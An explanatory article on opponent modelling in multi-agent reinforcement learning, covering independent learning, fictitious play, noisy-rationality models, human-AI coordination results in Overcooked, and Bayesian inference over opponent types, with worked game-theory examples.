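# Opponent modelling in multi-agent learning: how learners represent other agents and how the errors are exploited

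## What does it mean for a learner to model another agent?

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that learn while other agents act in the same environment, so each system's reward depends on what the others do. Examples include poker programs, trading algorithms and self-driving cars at a junction. Such a system has to assume something about how the others behave, even if nobody wrote the assumption down, and opponent modelling is the study of these assumptions.

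Albrecht and Stone's survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes in some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction of that agent's next action, goal, or type of behaviour, such as "defensive" or "aggressive". The term is also used more widely for whatever a system assumes or predicts about another agent's behaviour, including assumptions that the system never represents as predictions. This wider sense is more useful for questions of exploitation.

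The "opponent" in opponent modelling may be a partner. Albrecht and Stone explain that much of the early work dealt with competitive games such as chess, and the name stuck. A wrong assumption about a partner can also lower a learner's payoff. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a game in which two agents receive the same payoff and each picks one of three actions. If both pick the first, each receives 10; if both pick the second, 6; and if both pick the third, 4. If one picks the first and the other the second, each receives −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. A learner that assumes its partner chooses uniformly at random expects −3.33 from the first action, −4.67 from the second and 1.33 from the third. Two such learners therefore settle on the third action and receive 4 each, when they could have received 10 by both picking the first.

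### Games, policies and equilibria

The standard formal setting is the Markov game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the "stochastic game". It consists of:

- a set of agents, and a set of states the world can be in;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agents take actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in state $s$;
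- for each agent, a payoff (or reward) function $R_i$, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later payoffs count for less.

At each step of a Markov game, all agents see the state and act at the same time. A Markov game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

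Agent $i$'s policy, $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$, gives the probability that it takes each action $a_i$ in each situation $s$. How well a policy does depends on the other agents' policies. A best response is a policy that gets the most reward against a given set of policies for the other agents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

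In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a single value, which is the payoff an agent can guarantee itself however well the other plays. General-sum games place no restriction on the payoffs, so agents can have both shared and conflicting interests, and there may be several equilibria with very different payoffs.

Two small games recur throughout this subject. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models to play both, using the payoffs below. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

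**Matching pennies**

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which the row player wins when the coins match and the column player wins when they differ. If either player favours heads or tails, the other can win more than half the time. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to choose each side with probability 1/2, and the value of the game is 0.

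The prisoner's dilemma is a general-sum game. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium in a single round is mutual defection, where each player gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. When the game is repeated, a policy can depend on earlier rounds, so a player can make its cooperation conditional on the other's.

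### Folding the other agent into the environment

Suppose agent $j$ follows a fixed policy $\pi_j$ that depends only on the current state. From agent $i$'s side, the chance of reaching $s'$ after taking action $a_i$ is then an average over what $j$ might do:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)$$

The same averaging applies to the payoffs. Agent $j$ no longer appears on the left-hand side. Its choices are now part of the environment's randomness, leaving a single-agent problem.

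If the column player in matching pennies shows heads 70 per cent of the time, the row player earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round by playing heads and −0.4 by playing tails. The row player can choose between them as if they were two slot machines with different average payouts, without using game theory.

Garrido-Merchán shows that the best policy in the folded problem is exactly a best response to $\pi_j$. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) gives the same formula and concludes that an agent facing fixed opponents can ignore them and use standard Q-learning, which estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each state.

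An attacker facing a frozen system can also treat the other agent's policy as fixed. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) does this, which turns the search for a way to beat the victim into an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

The solution is good only against the opponent whose behaviour went into the average. He et al. built a small simulated soccer game in which a goal is worth one point and the opponent has an offensive and a defensive mode. Against the offensive mode, a learner trained only on that mode averaged 0.897, while a learner trained only on the defensive mode averaged −0.272, which means it lost more often than it won. The opposite mistake did much less harm. Against the defensive mode, the learner trained on the offensive mode averaged 0.480, compared with 0.504 for the learner trained on the defensive mode.

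A more serious problem arises when $\pi_j$ responds to what the learner does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a tit-for-tat opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner that treats this opponent as part of the environment estimates only its overall frequency of cooperation, $p$, and misses that $p$ depends on the learner's own behaviour. By that estimate, cooperating earns $3p$ a round and defecting earns $4p + (1 - p) = 3p + 1$. Defection looks better by exactly 1 for every possible $p$, so more data on how often the opponent cooperates will never correct the error. The learner defects, the opponent copies it, and the learner ends up earning 1 a round when steady cooperation would have earned 3.

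Adding the learner's own last move to the state fixes this particular case. Tit-for-tat remembers nothing else, so the problem becomes a proper single-agent one again. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating for ever is worth 30 and defecting for ever only 13. Garrido-Merchán states the general rule that an opponent with a finite memory can still be treated as part of the environment, provided the state includes what the opponent remembers.

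Usually the learner cannot see that memory and has to infer it from what it observes. This makes the problem partially observable, which is much harder. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) shows how a single opponent, following one fixed rule that depends on the history of play, can reproduce any partially observable problem. An opponent whose rule never changes can therefore still be very hard to learn against. For this reason, a "stationary" opponent has to be one that neither changes over time nor reacts to what the learner does.

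If the other agent is also learning, each of its updates changes $\pi_j$ and therefore $T_i$. The learner is then trying to solve a problem that keeps changing, using stored experience of policies the other agent no longer follows. The usual proof that Q-learning converges does not cover this case. Garrido-Merchán treats the changing problem as a failure of the modelling assumption, not a difficulty of implementation, and that seems right, since a faster computer or a bigger network would not make the assumption true.

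### Explicit models, implicit models and no model

An explicit model is a separate component that predicts another agent's actions, goals, beliefs or type. The oldest example, and one of the simplest, is fictitious play, which dates from 1951. Each player counts the other's past moves and uses their frequencies as a forecast. After seven heads and three tails, the forecast is heads with probability 0.7. One can read that number, compare it with what happens next, and use it in any planning method.

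An implicit model is an assumption about other agents built into a policy or a training procedure, with no separate predictor. In the main system of He and colleagues, for example, one neural network estimates the value of actions. A second network takes in a record of the opponent's behaviour (how often it made each kind of move, what it did last, how often it took the ball from the learner) and passes a learned code to the first. The code affects play but is not a forecast of anything in particular.

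Having no opponent model at all is rarer than it sounds. A player who tosses a fair coin in matching pennies has no model and needs none, because its expected payoff is 0 against every opponent. A learner that treats the other agents as part of the environment does not really lack a model, though people often describe it that way. It assumes that the others are stationary, and its policy is tuned to how they behaved during training. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020) calls this approach "not quite the same as no opponent model", and Albrecht and Stone list it under implicit modelling.

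*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead counts a network as explicit if it encodes the opponent's behaviour in an internal representation, and keeps "implicit" for methods whose finished policies have no explicit mechanism for adapting to new opponents. By that standard, the soccer system counts as explicit. Requiring a separate predictor has the advantage that an engineer can inspect and check any model that counts as explicit. Albrecht and Stone name this as one of the main benefits of explicit models, but they also suggest that an implicit model may exploit the links between modelling and planning more naturally, because it merges the two.

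Explicitly predicting an opponent's actions does not necessarily improve a learner's performance. Against a soccer opponent that switched modes at random between games, He and colleagues' plain learner averaged 0.616 late in training, while two versions with an opponent network averaged 0.660 and 0.675. Training these versions to predict the opponent's action as well raised the first average to 0.672 and lowered the second to 0.664. The opponent network helped, but adding the prediction task made little difference, at least in a game this small.

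### Exploitability

Researchers use exploitability to measure how much a policy could lose because of its weaknesses. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is how much a best-responding opponent wins beyond the value of the game. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it equivalently from the player's side, as the value of the game minus the policy's worst-case payoff.

Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The value of the game is 0. An opponent who always plays the same move earns, on average:

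- with rock: ¼ − ¼ = 0;
- with paper: ½ − ¼ = ¼;
- with scissors: ¼ − ½ = −¼.

Paper is the best response to this player, whose exploitability is a quarter of a point per round. Exploitability depends only on the player's own policy, but it might never show up in ordinary results because scores also depend on the opponent's policy. For example, this player breaks even against someone who chooses all three moves equally often and beats someone who always plays scissors.

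The gap between the two can be large. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an agent with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm on Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game. Against a strong program that approximates equilibrium play, it lost 0.72 a game. Best responses to it would have won 4.78 in total over the two seats at the table, or 2.39 a game. A player choosing its actions uniformly at random would have given up 4.74 in total, so by this measure training had left the agent marginally worse than random. (Some authors, these among them, report exploitability as an average over both players' policies, so figures from different papers do not always compare directly.)

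The exact amount a policy would lose to a best response can be computed only for fairly small games, because finding a true best response requires going through the whole game. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and the no-limit version has about $10^{160}$. Timbers and colleagues therefore freeze the policy under test, treat it as part of the environment and train an attacker against it. The attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win. If the attacker finds no weakness, that is little evidence that the policy has none, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

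Exploitability also measures only the worst case. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play has the same exploitability as a program that resigns on the first move. They suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs. The definition does not carry over directly to general-sum games, where one side's loss need not equal the other's gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, a steady cooperator loses 3 a round when its partner starts defecting, while the partner gains only 1.

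## What does treating other agents as noise amount to?

Treating other agents "as noise" can mean three things. An independent learner treats the others as part of the environment's randomness and keeps no record of them. In fictitious play, the learner assumes that another agent draws its moves from a fixed distribution, which it estimates by counting past moves. In models of noisy rationality, the learner assumes that another agent is sensible but prone to independent random errors.

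Suppose the column player in matching pennies has shown heads in seven of the last ten rounds. An independent learner in the row seat stores only its average payoff for each side of the coin. A fictitious player estimates a 0.7 chance of heads and works out that heads is the best reply. A model built on noisy rationality uses the column player's payoffs instead of the record. If the row player has been tossing a fair coin, the column player has the same expected payoff from either side, so the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 despite the seven heads.

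### Independent learning

Independent learning runs a separate copy of a single-agent algorithm for each agent. Each copy's transition probabilities $T_i$ average over what the other agents might do. Every update to another agent's policy changes $T_i$, but the learner treats $T_i$ as fixed. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) classes such methods as "ignore", the least sophisticated of its five categories, and observes that they in effect treat changes in the others' behaviour as random fluctuations. Unlike random fluctuations, a change of policy does not average out over many rounds.

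The name for this problem is non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* expresses it as

$$J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_k) \neq J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_{k+1})$$

where $J^i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\pi^{-i}_k$ stands for everyone else's policies after update $k$. Agent $i$ can leave its own policy alone and still find that it earns more or less than before. When both sides learn, they may chase each other indefinitely. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where one agent's taste for paper teaches the other to play scissors, which gives the first a reason to change again.

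Treating other agents as noise causes the most trouble when a learner reuses stored experience. Q-learning with neural networks usually relies on a replay buffer, a store of past moves and their results that the algorithm samples repeatedly. Suppose the column player used to show heads 70 per cent of the time and an update has cut this to 30 per cent. Tails now earns the row player 0.4 a round, but if half the buffer dates from before the update and half from after it, heads and tails both average 0 in the stored data.

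The learner could discard the old rounds, but then it would have less data to learn from. It could instead reweight them, using a correction described by Papoudakis and colleagues that multiplies each stored round by the other agent's current probability of making its recorded move, divided by its old probability. In the example, old rounds with heads get a weight of 3/7 and old rounds with tails 7/3. The average payoff from playing heads is then 0.7 × 3/7 − 0.3 × 7/3 = −0.4, which is correct. This correction significantly improved independent Q-learning on one StarCraft task. But it requires the other agent's old and new probabilities, which a team can log during its own training but a rival has no reason to share.

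### Centralised training

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that non-stationarity gets worse the less the agents know about each other's policies. Centralised training supplies some of that knowledge while the agents are still in the simulator.

In MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, 2017), each agent has two networks. The actor picks an action based on the agent's own observation, $a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$. The critic, $Q_i(o_1, \dots, o_n, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, estimates the agent's long-run payoff from everyone's observations and actions, and the actor learns from these estimates. Giving the critic everyone's actions helps because the distribution of the next state given the current state and those actions, $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, stays the same when an agent's policy changes.

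Papoudakis and colleagues conclude that each agent then perceives the environment as stationary. This is right for a single step, but the long-run payoff still depends on what the others do afterwards, so the critic's target also changes, though less erratically.

QMIX works only for teams with a shared reward. Each agent keeps its own action values $Q_i$, and a mixing network combines them into a value for the team, $Q_{tot}$, under the constraint

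$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Raising one agent's value therefore never lowers the team's value, $Q_{tot}$. If each agent takes its own highest-valued action, the joint action maximises $Q_{tot}$.

The critic and the mixing network are used only in training. At deployment, each agent's policy takes in only its own observations, as in independent learning, and it is fitted to the partners that were present in training. Neither method includes a mechanism for recognising a new opponent and adapting to it. A policy with a memory of the episode can still respond to unusual moves, but those responses have been trained only on the behaviour that occurred in training. A variant of MADDPG trains the critic for the worst case, as if the other agents were trying to reduce the agent's reward. This makes the policy more robust to altered opponents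 but does not help it tell them apart.

### The case for ignoring the others

Independent learning takes little computation. A central controller choosing for five agents with six actions each has $6^5$ = 7,776 joint actions to consider, while five independent learners consider six each. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), which uses multi-agent learning to study the suppression of carbon prices in Europe, adds that independent learning needs few changes to the single-agent algorithm, has fewer settings to tune, and uses memory that grows only linearly with the number of agents. The paper gives credit assignment as the drawback. When several agents affect a reward, an independent learner is not guaranteed to work out which of them produced it.

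The algorithm in question is independent PPO. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, shifts a policy towards actions that did better than expected and limits the size of each shift. In the independent version, agent $i$ adjusts its policy's parameters $\phi_i$ along

$$\nabla_{\phi_i} J(\phi_i) \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}_i(h_i, a_i)\, \nabla_{\phi_i} \log \pi(a_i \mid h_i; \phi_i)\right]$$

where $h_i$ summarises what the agent has observed so far and $\hat{A}_i$ is how much better the action turned out than the agent's own critic predicted. No other agent's action appears anywhere in the formula. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) nevertheless calls the method "a stronger baseline in cooperative settings than its simplicity suggests", citing work by de Witt and colleagues from 2020. Two features of PPO probably help.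 It discards its data after each round of updates, so little experience has time to go stale, and because each policy moves only a little at a time, so does everyone else's environment.

Centralised training can still do better than independent learning. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) reports that, in a board game that mixes cooperation and competition, PPO with a shared critic learned faster than independent learners and kept getting higher rewards.

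A bigger reservation is that such scores usually come from agents that trained together. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) also reports scores for agents paired across separate training runs. In a nine-card version of the cooperative card game Yokai, independent PPO averaged 7.5 with its own training partner, which no other system in the comparison beat. With partners from other runs of the same algorithm, it averaged 1.6. Encouraging more random play during training raised the average with these unfamiliar partners to 4.1 and left the average with its own partner at 7.5. With sixteen cards, independent PPO scored 0 even with its own partner. Ignoring the other agents can therefore work well for training a team that will stay together, at least when the task is small enough.

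### Fictitious play

A fictitious player does keep a record of the other agent. In round $t$ it estimates the probability of each of the opponent's actions $a$ by its past frequency, and then picks the best reply to that estimate:

$$\hat{p}_t(a) = \frac{\text{number of times the opponent has played } a}{t-1}, \qquad a_i^t = \arg\max_{a_i} \sum_a \hat{p}_t(a)\, R_i(a_i, a)$$

This approach is hard to improve on if the opponent draws its moves from a fixed distribution. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) discusses the one-player version, "follow the leader", which always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. It is optimal when each round's payoffs are independent draws from one unknown distribution.

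Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if both players use fictitious play in a zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the frequencies of their moves approach an equilibrium. In general-sum games the frequencies may never settle, and in 1964 Shapley gave an example with three actions per player in which play cycles for ever.

A rival who knows the rule can still exploit a fictitious player. Suppose the learner is playing matching pennies and wins when the coins match. It plays heads whenever its counts are tied, and otherwise shows the side that the rival has shown more often. The rival can keep the same counts, predict the learner's move, and show the opposite side.

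| Round | Rival's heads and tails so far | Learner's estimate of heads | Learner plays | Rival plays | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | none | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | Tails | Heads | −1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 1/3 | Tails | Heads | −1 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 1/2 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 2/5 | Tails | Heads | −1 |
| 7 | 3, 3 | 1/2 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
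| 8 | 3, 4 | 3/7 | Tails | Heads | −1 |
| 9 | 4, 4 | 1/2 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 10 | 4, 5 | 4/9 | Tails | Heads | −1 |

After ten rounds each player has shown five heads and five tails, exactly the equilibrium proportions, but the learner has lost ten points. It would have broken even by playing heads every time or tails every time. More data would not have helped, because its counts were accurate throughout and the rival's next move depended on them. Breaking ties with a coin toss would halve the learner's expected loss, because the rival could no longer predict the odd-numbered rounds, but the rival would still win all the even-numbered ones.

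Hartline shows that the same problem affects every learner that does not randomise. An adversary who can compute the learner's next action can set the reward for that action to 0 and the reward for every other action to 1. The learner then scores nothing, while playing some single action throughout would have scored at least half a point per round on average. For some learners that randomise, this shortfall per round, known as regret, is guaranteed to shrink towards zero.

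### Noisy rationality

The third assumption gives the other agent more credit. If $Q(s, a)$ is how much agent $j$ stands to gain in the long run from action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s, a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s, a'))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how rational the agent is. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it settles on the best action. For example, if the row player in matching pennies shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the column player expects a payoff of 0.2 from tails and −0.2 from heads. Under the formula, the column player shows tails 60 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 88 per cent of the time with $\beta = 5$.

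Roboticists usually call this Boltzmann rationality, and game theorists call it logit quantal response. Since the value of an action depends on what the others do, game theorists define an equilibrium by requiring each player's noisy choices to be a noisy response to everyone else's noisy choices.

The model is attractive because it needs very little data. If we know what a person wants, we need to estimate only one number to predict their behaviour in situations nobody has observed, though an opponent can tamper with the moves a system uses to estimate it. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, credit the model with successes such as robots that infer a person's goal and help them reach it.

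They object to treating the errors as independent. They describe a commuter who has three routes to work and takes route A for four days, although B is the shortest. On the fifth day, a Boltzmann model given the commuter's goal still predicts B with the same probability as on the first day, because under the model each choice depends only on the current state. Adjusting $\beta$ does not help. It changes the predicted rate of mistakes, but for every positive $\beta$ the better route gets the higher probability, so no positive value can describe somebody who reliably takes the worse one.

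People are like this commuter much of the time. They tend to repeat the same action in the same situation, whether from bias, muscle memory or limited capacity to think it over, and Laidlaw and Dragan cite psychological research in support. An error made today is therefore evidence about tomorrow. Their remedy is to apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single courses of action:

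$$p(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi))$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but each person has one policy and sticks to it, and observing a few moves narrows down which one.

Suppose 20 per cent of commuters habitually take route A, 70 per cent B and 10 per cent C, and that each follows this habit nine days in ten and otherwise picks one of the other two routes at random. Before we have seen a commuter travel, the chance that they will take A is 22 per cent. After we see them take A once, the chance that they will take it on the next trip rises to about 75 per cent, and after four trips by A it rises to about 90 per cent. Under a model with independent errors, it would stay at 22 per cent.

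### People and machines in Overcooked

Much of the evidence on how well these assumptions work with people comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and both receive 20 points. Some of the five kitchens have narrow passages where the cooks collide, and in one kitchen neither cook can finish a soup alone.

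Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The first trained with copies of itself, the second in a population of similar agents, and the third with a network that imitated human players. The network had learned from about 16 recorded games between people in each kitchen. Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the imitator scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant.

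The agents trained by self-play had become narrowly specialised. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited there for a soup while the human was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they had learned to play with traffic flowing in one direction, and kept colliding with any human coming the other way until the human gave way.

The winning agent also treated its partner as part of the environment, so its win is not clear evidence for modelling the partner over ignoring it. Carroll and colleagues put the imitator inside the simulator, counted its moves as part of the kitchen's dynamics and ran ordinary PPO. The agents differed in whose behaviour they averaged over during training. Using a human model did not always help, either. A planning program that relied on the imitator got stuck in loops when paired with a second imitator trained on different games.

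Carroll and colleagues also explain why self-play had done so well in competitive games. In one small zero-sum example, a planner expects the opponent to play perfectly and counts on winning 3 points. The opponent blunders, and the planner gets 7. In a matching example with a shared payoff, the planner counts on 8 points, the partner blunders, and both get 1. Overestimating a rival costs the planner nothing in the first game, whereas overestimating a partner is expensive in the second. (The protection is not complete even in zero-sum games, as self-play programs for Go and simulated robots have shown.)

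Laidlaw and Dragan used the recordings from the same study to test noisy rationality. In three of the kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted people's next moves no better than random guessing. Their own model, which updated its estimate of the person's policy during games of under three minutes, came close to an imitator trained on far more human data. Agents trained with it as a partner also outperformed those trained with the Boltzmann model, though only with a simulated human. Surprisingly, giving those agents a memory of the human's earlier moves made little difference to their scores. The improvement in teamwork seems to have come from training with more realistic partners rather than from adapting to the current one.

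#### What later work changed

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. Carroll and colleagues raised another explanation for their result. The imitator was erratic, so training with it may have helped by exposing the agent to more varied situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They doubted this, but later work has largely supported it.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each at three stages: untrained, half-competent and expert. A new agent then learned to work with all of these frozen partners. In a study with 114 people, it outscored both self-play agents and agents trained with a model that imitated humans, although it had never seen human data. Including the untrained and half-competent partners in training raised the agent's score with a simulated human from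 4.7 to 10.6 deliveries a game.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the variety explanation directly. They trained ten PPO agents by ordinary self-play and paired them with each other. The only change when they repeated the training was that games began from situations that had come up when mismatched agents played together, so each agent still trained only with itself.

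| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: strangers | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, ignoring the partner barely lowered scores even without varied starts, probably because there are few good ways to play them. In the others, varied starts more than doubled the scores with strangers or brought them close to the scores with a familiar partner. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures were largely due to unfamiliar situations. That is fair for Forced Coordination, but in Coordination Ring the gap only shrank from 118 points to 71. The strangers were also other AI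 agents, not people.

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training a single agent on many different kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a generator that can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. They trained their agent with plain independent PPO in self-play, without a model of other agents or a variety of partners. When paired with people, it scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners in a single kitchen, and participants rated it above every other method as a collaborator. This is the best evidence so far that a learner can ignore its partner and still work well with people if its training is varied enough.

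However, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that agents trained in varied kitchens alone still form private conventions. In a simple foraging game where both the partner and the layout were new, such an agent scored only about half as much as one trained with both varied partners and varied layouts. The better agent also had to predict the next state of the game during training, which it can hardly do without anticipating its partner's move, and removing this task lowered its scores with unfamiliar partners. With 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens, it had the highest average score of the six methods tested. Zhang and colleagues could also estimate the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, so the most successful agent in this line of work does contain something like a model of its partner.

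People's consistent habits also continue to cause problems. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues added onions to the tomato soups, which made them worthless. Its training partners had all pursued the same reward, with varying skill, so none had such a preference. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that the 25 players in its study followed several different conventions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested agents with 40 people, scores with people were still generally lower than scores between AI agents. The paper attributes this to differences in the participants' experience of the game.

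The newest results come from language models that write the policy as a computer program. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents the rules of a harder version of Overcooked, in which each cook lacks some of the information. They asked for a program that would cooperate with independently written partners, but let the agents test each draft only against copies of itself. In one kitchen, ordinary self-play agents averaged 154 with their own partner and −55 with strangers, and varied starts raised their average with strangers only to −17. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 134 with both. In another kitchen, where no fixed convention works and the cooks have to establish one as they play, its programs averaged 218 with strangers, compared with −30 for self-play.

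The feedback was the same as in self-play, but the model had already learned a good deal about how others might approach the task, and its instructions were to allow for those approaches. Some of the programs predict how a partner will respond and agree on conventions during the game. The unfamiliar partners in these kitchens were programs from other runs with the same model. Chirra and colleagues came closest to human partners in the card game Hanabi, where they used bots that follow human players' conventions or had learned from records of human games.

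## How do systems build models of other agents?

A fictitious player models its opponent as a single set of action frequencies. The rival that beat it ten times in a row at matching pennies simply switched sides every round, a pattern the frequencies could not show. Other methods record or infer more about the opponent, and they differ in what they take as input, what they predict, and how the prediction affects the agent's own choices.

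### Reconstructing a policy from observed actions

The simplest improvement is to keep separate counts for separate situations. A learner that counted what the rival did after showing heads, and what it did after showing tails, would have had the pattern after three rounds. (A rival that knew about the new rule could predict that one too, and win again.)

Albrecht and Stone call this family of methods policy reconstruction. The input is a record of the opponent's moves and the situations in which it made them, and the output is a probability for each action it might take next. A planner can then simulate many continuations of the game, drawing the opponent's moves from the model, and choose the action that does best on average.

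The hard part is choosing which features of the past to count by. A model that leaves out a relevant feature will predict badly, as the learner facing tit-for-tat did, but a model that includes every feature needs too much data. A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a model that looks back five rounds needs $4^5$ = 1,024 separate sets of frequencies, most of which will stay empty for a long time. Some methods therefore search for the shortest memory that predicts about as well as a longer one. Others look for the smallest finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) that reproduces every observed move. That problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

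Starting from a sensible guess also reduces the data needed. A poker program that Ganzfried and Sandholm built in 2011 first assumes that its opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, then shifts this assumption towards the opponent's observed action frequencies over more hands.

The frequencies of an opponent's past moves contain no information about what it wants, so they generalise poorly to new situations. Some methods instead infer the opponent's payoffs from its moves and predict that it will act to maximise them. These methods can handle new situations but fail with people who make the same mistake every day, like Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter. Plan recognition is a related approach that predicts an agent's goal and the steps it will take to reach it. Albrecht and Stone note that the vast majority of plan recognition methods assume the agent does not know it is being watched. An opponent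 that does know has reason to disguise its plan.

### Choosing from a list of types

Learning a policy from nothing takes many observations. If an agent has met similar opponents before, it can start from a list of complete policies, called types, and work out which one it is facing. It gives each type $\theta$ a starting probability, and after each observed action $a_t$ it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

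$$P(\theta \mid h_t, a_t) = \frac{P(a_t \mid \theta, h_t)\, P(\theta \mid h_t)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a_t \mid \theta', h_t)\, P(\theta' \mid h_t)}$$

where $h_t$ is the history of play so far.

Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma with two types of opponent. A "reciprocator" copies the learner's previous move nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite. A "defector" cooperates one time in ten, whatever the learner does. The learner starts by giving each a probability of 0.5, and it has just cooperated. If the opponent now cooperates, the probability that it is a reciprocator becomes

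$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

After a second cooperative move in reply to cooperation, the probability rises to 81/82, or about 0.99. A defection after that would bring it back to 0.9. The main advantage of this method is that two observations are enough for near certainty.

The learner can use the probabilities directly in its decision. Defecting always earns it 1 extra point in the current round. Against a reciprocator, defecting also cuts the chance of cooperation in the next round from 0.9 to 0.1, which lowers the learner's expected score in that round by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. A learner that looks one round ahead should therefore cooperate whenever the probability that its opponent is a reciprocator is above 1/2.4, or about 0.42.

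A learner that started with a probability of 0.3 would defect and never discover its mistake. Both types cooperate one time in ten after a defection, so their replies don't reveal which type the learner is facing. If the opponent is a reciprocator, this learner earns an average of 1.3 a round for ever, instead of the 2.7 it could have earned. Albrecht and Stone describe planners that take into account what an action might reveal about the opponent's type. Looking far ahead in this way takes a lot of computation, and a probing move may also change the opponent's behaviour in unintended ways.

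#### When the true type is missing

Suppose the opponent is a third type that ignores the learner and cooperates at random 60 per cent of the time. Over 20 rounds in which the learner always cooperates, the opponent cooperates 12 times and defects 8 times. Each cooperation multiplies the odds in favour of "reciprocator" by 9 and each defection divides them by 9, so the final odds are $9^4$ = 6,561 to 1. The learner is now 99.98 per cent sure that it faces a reciprocator. It keeps cooperating and earns an average of 1.8 a round, although defecting would earn 2.8.

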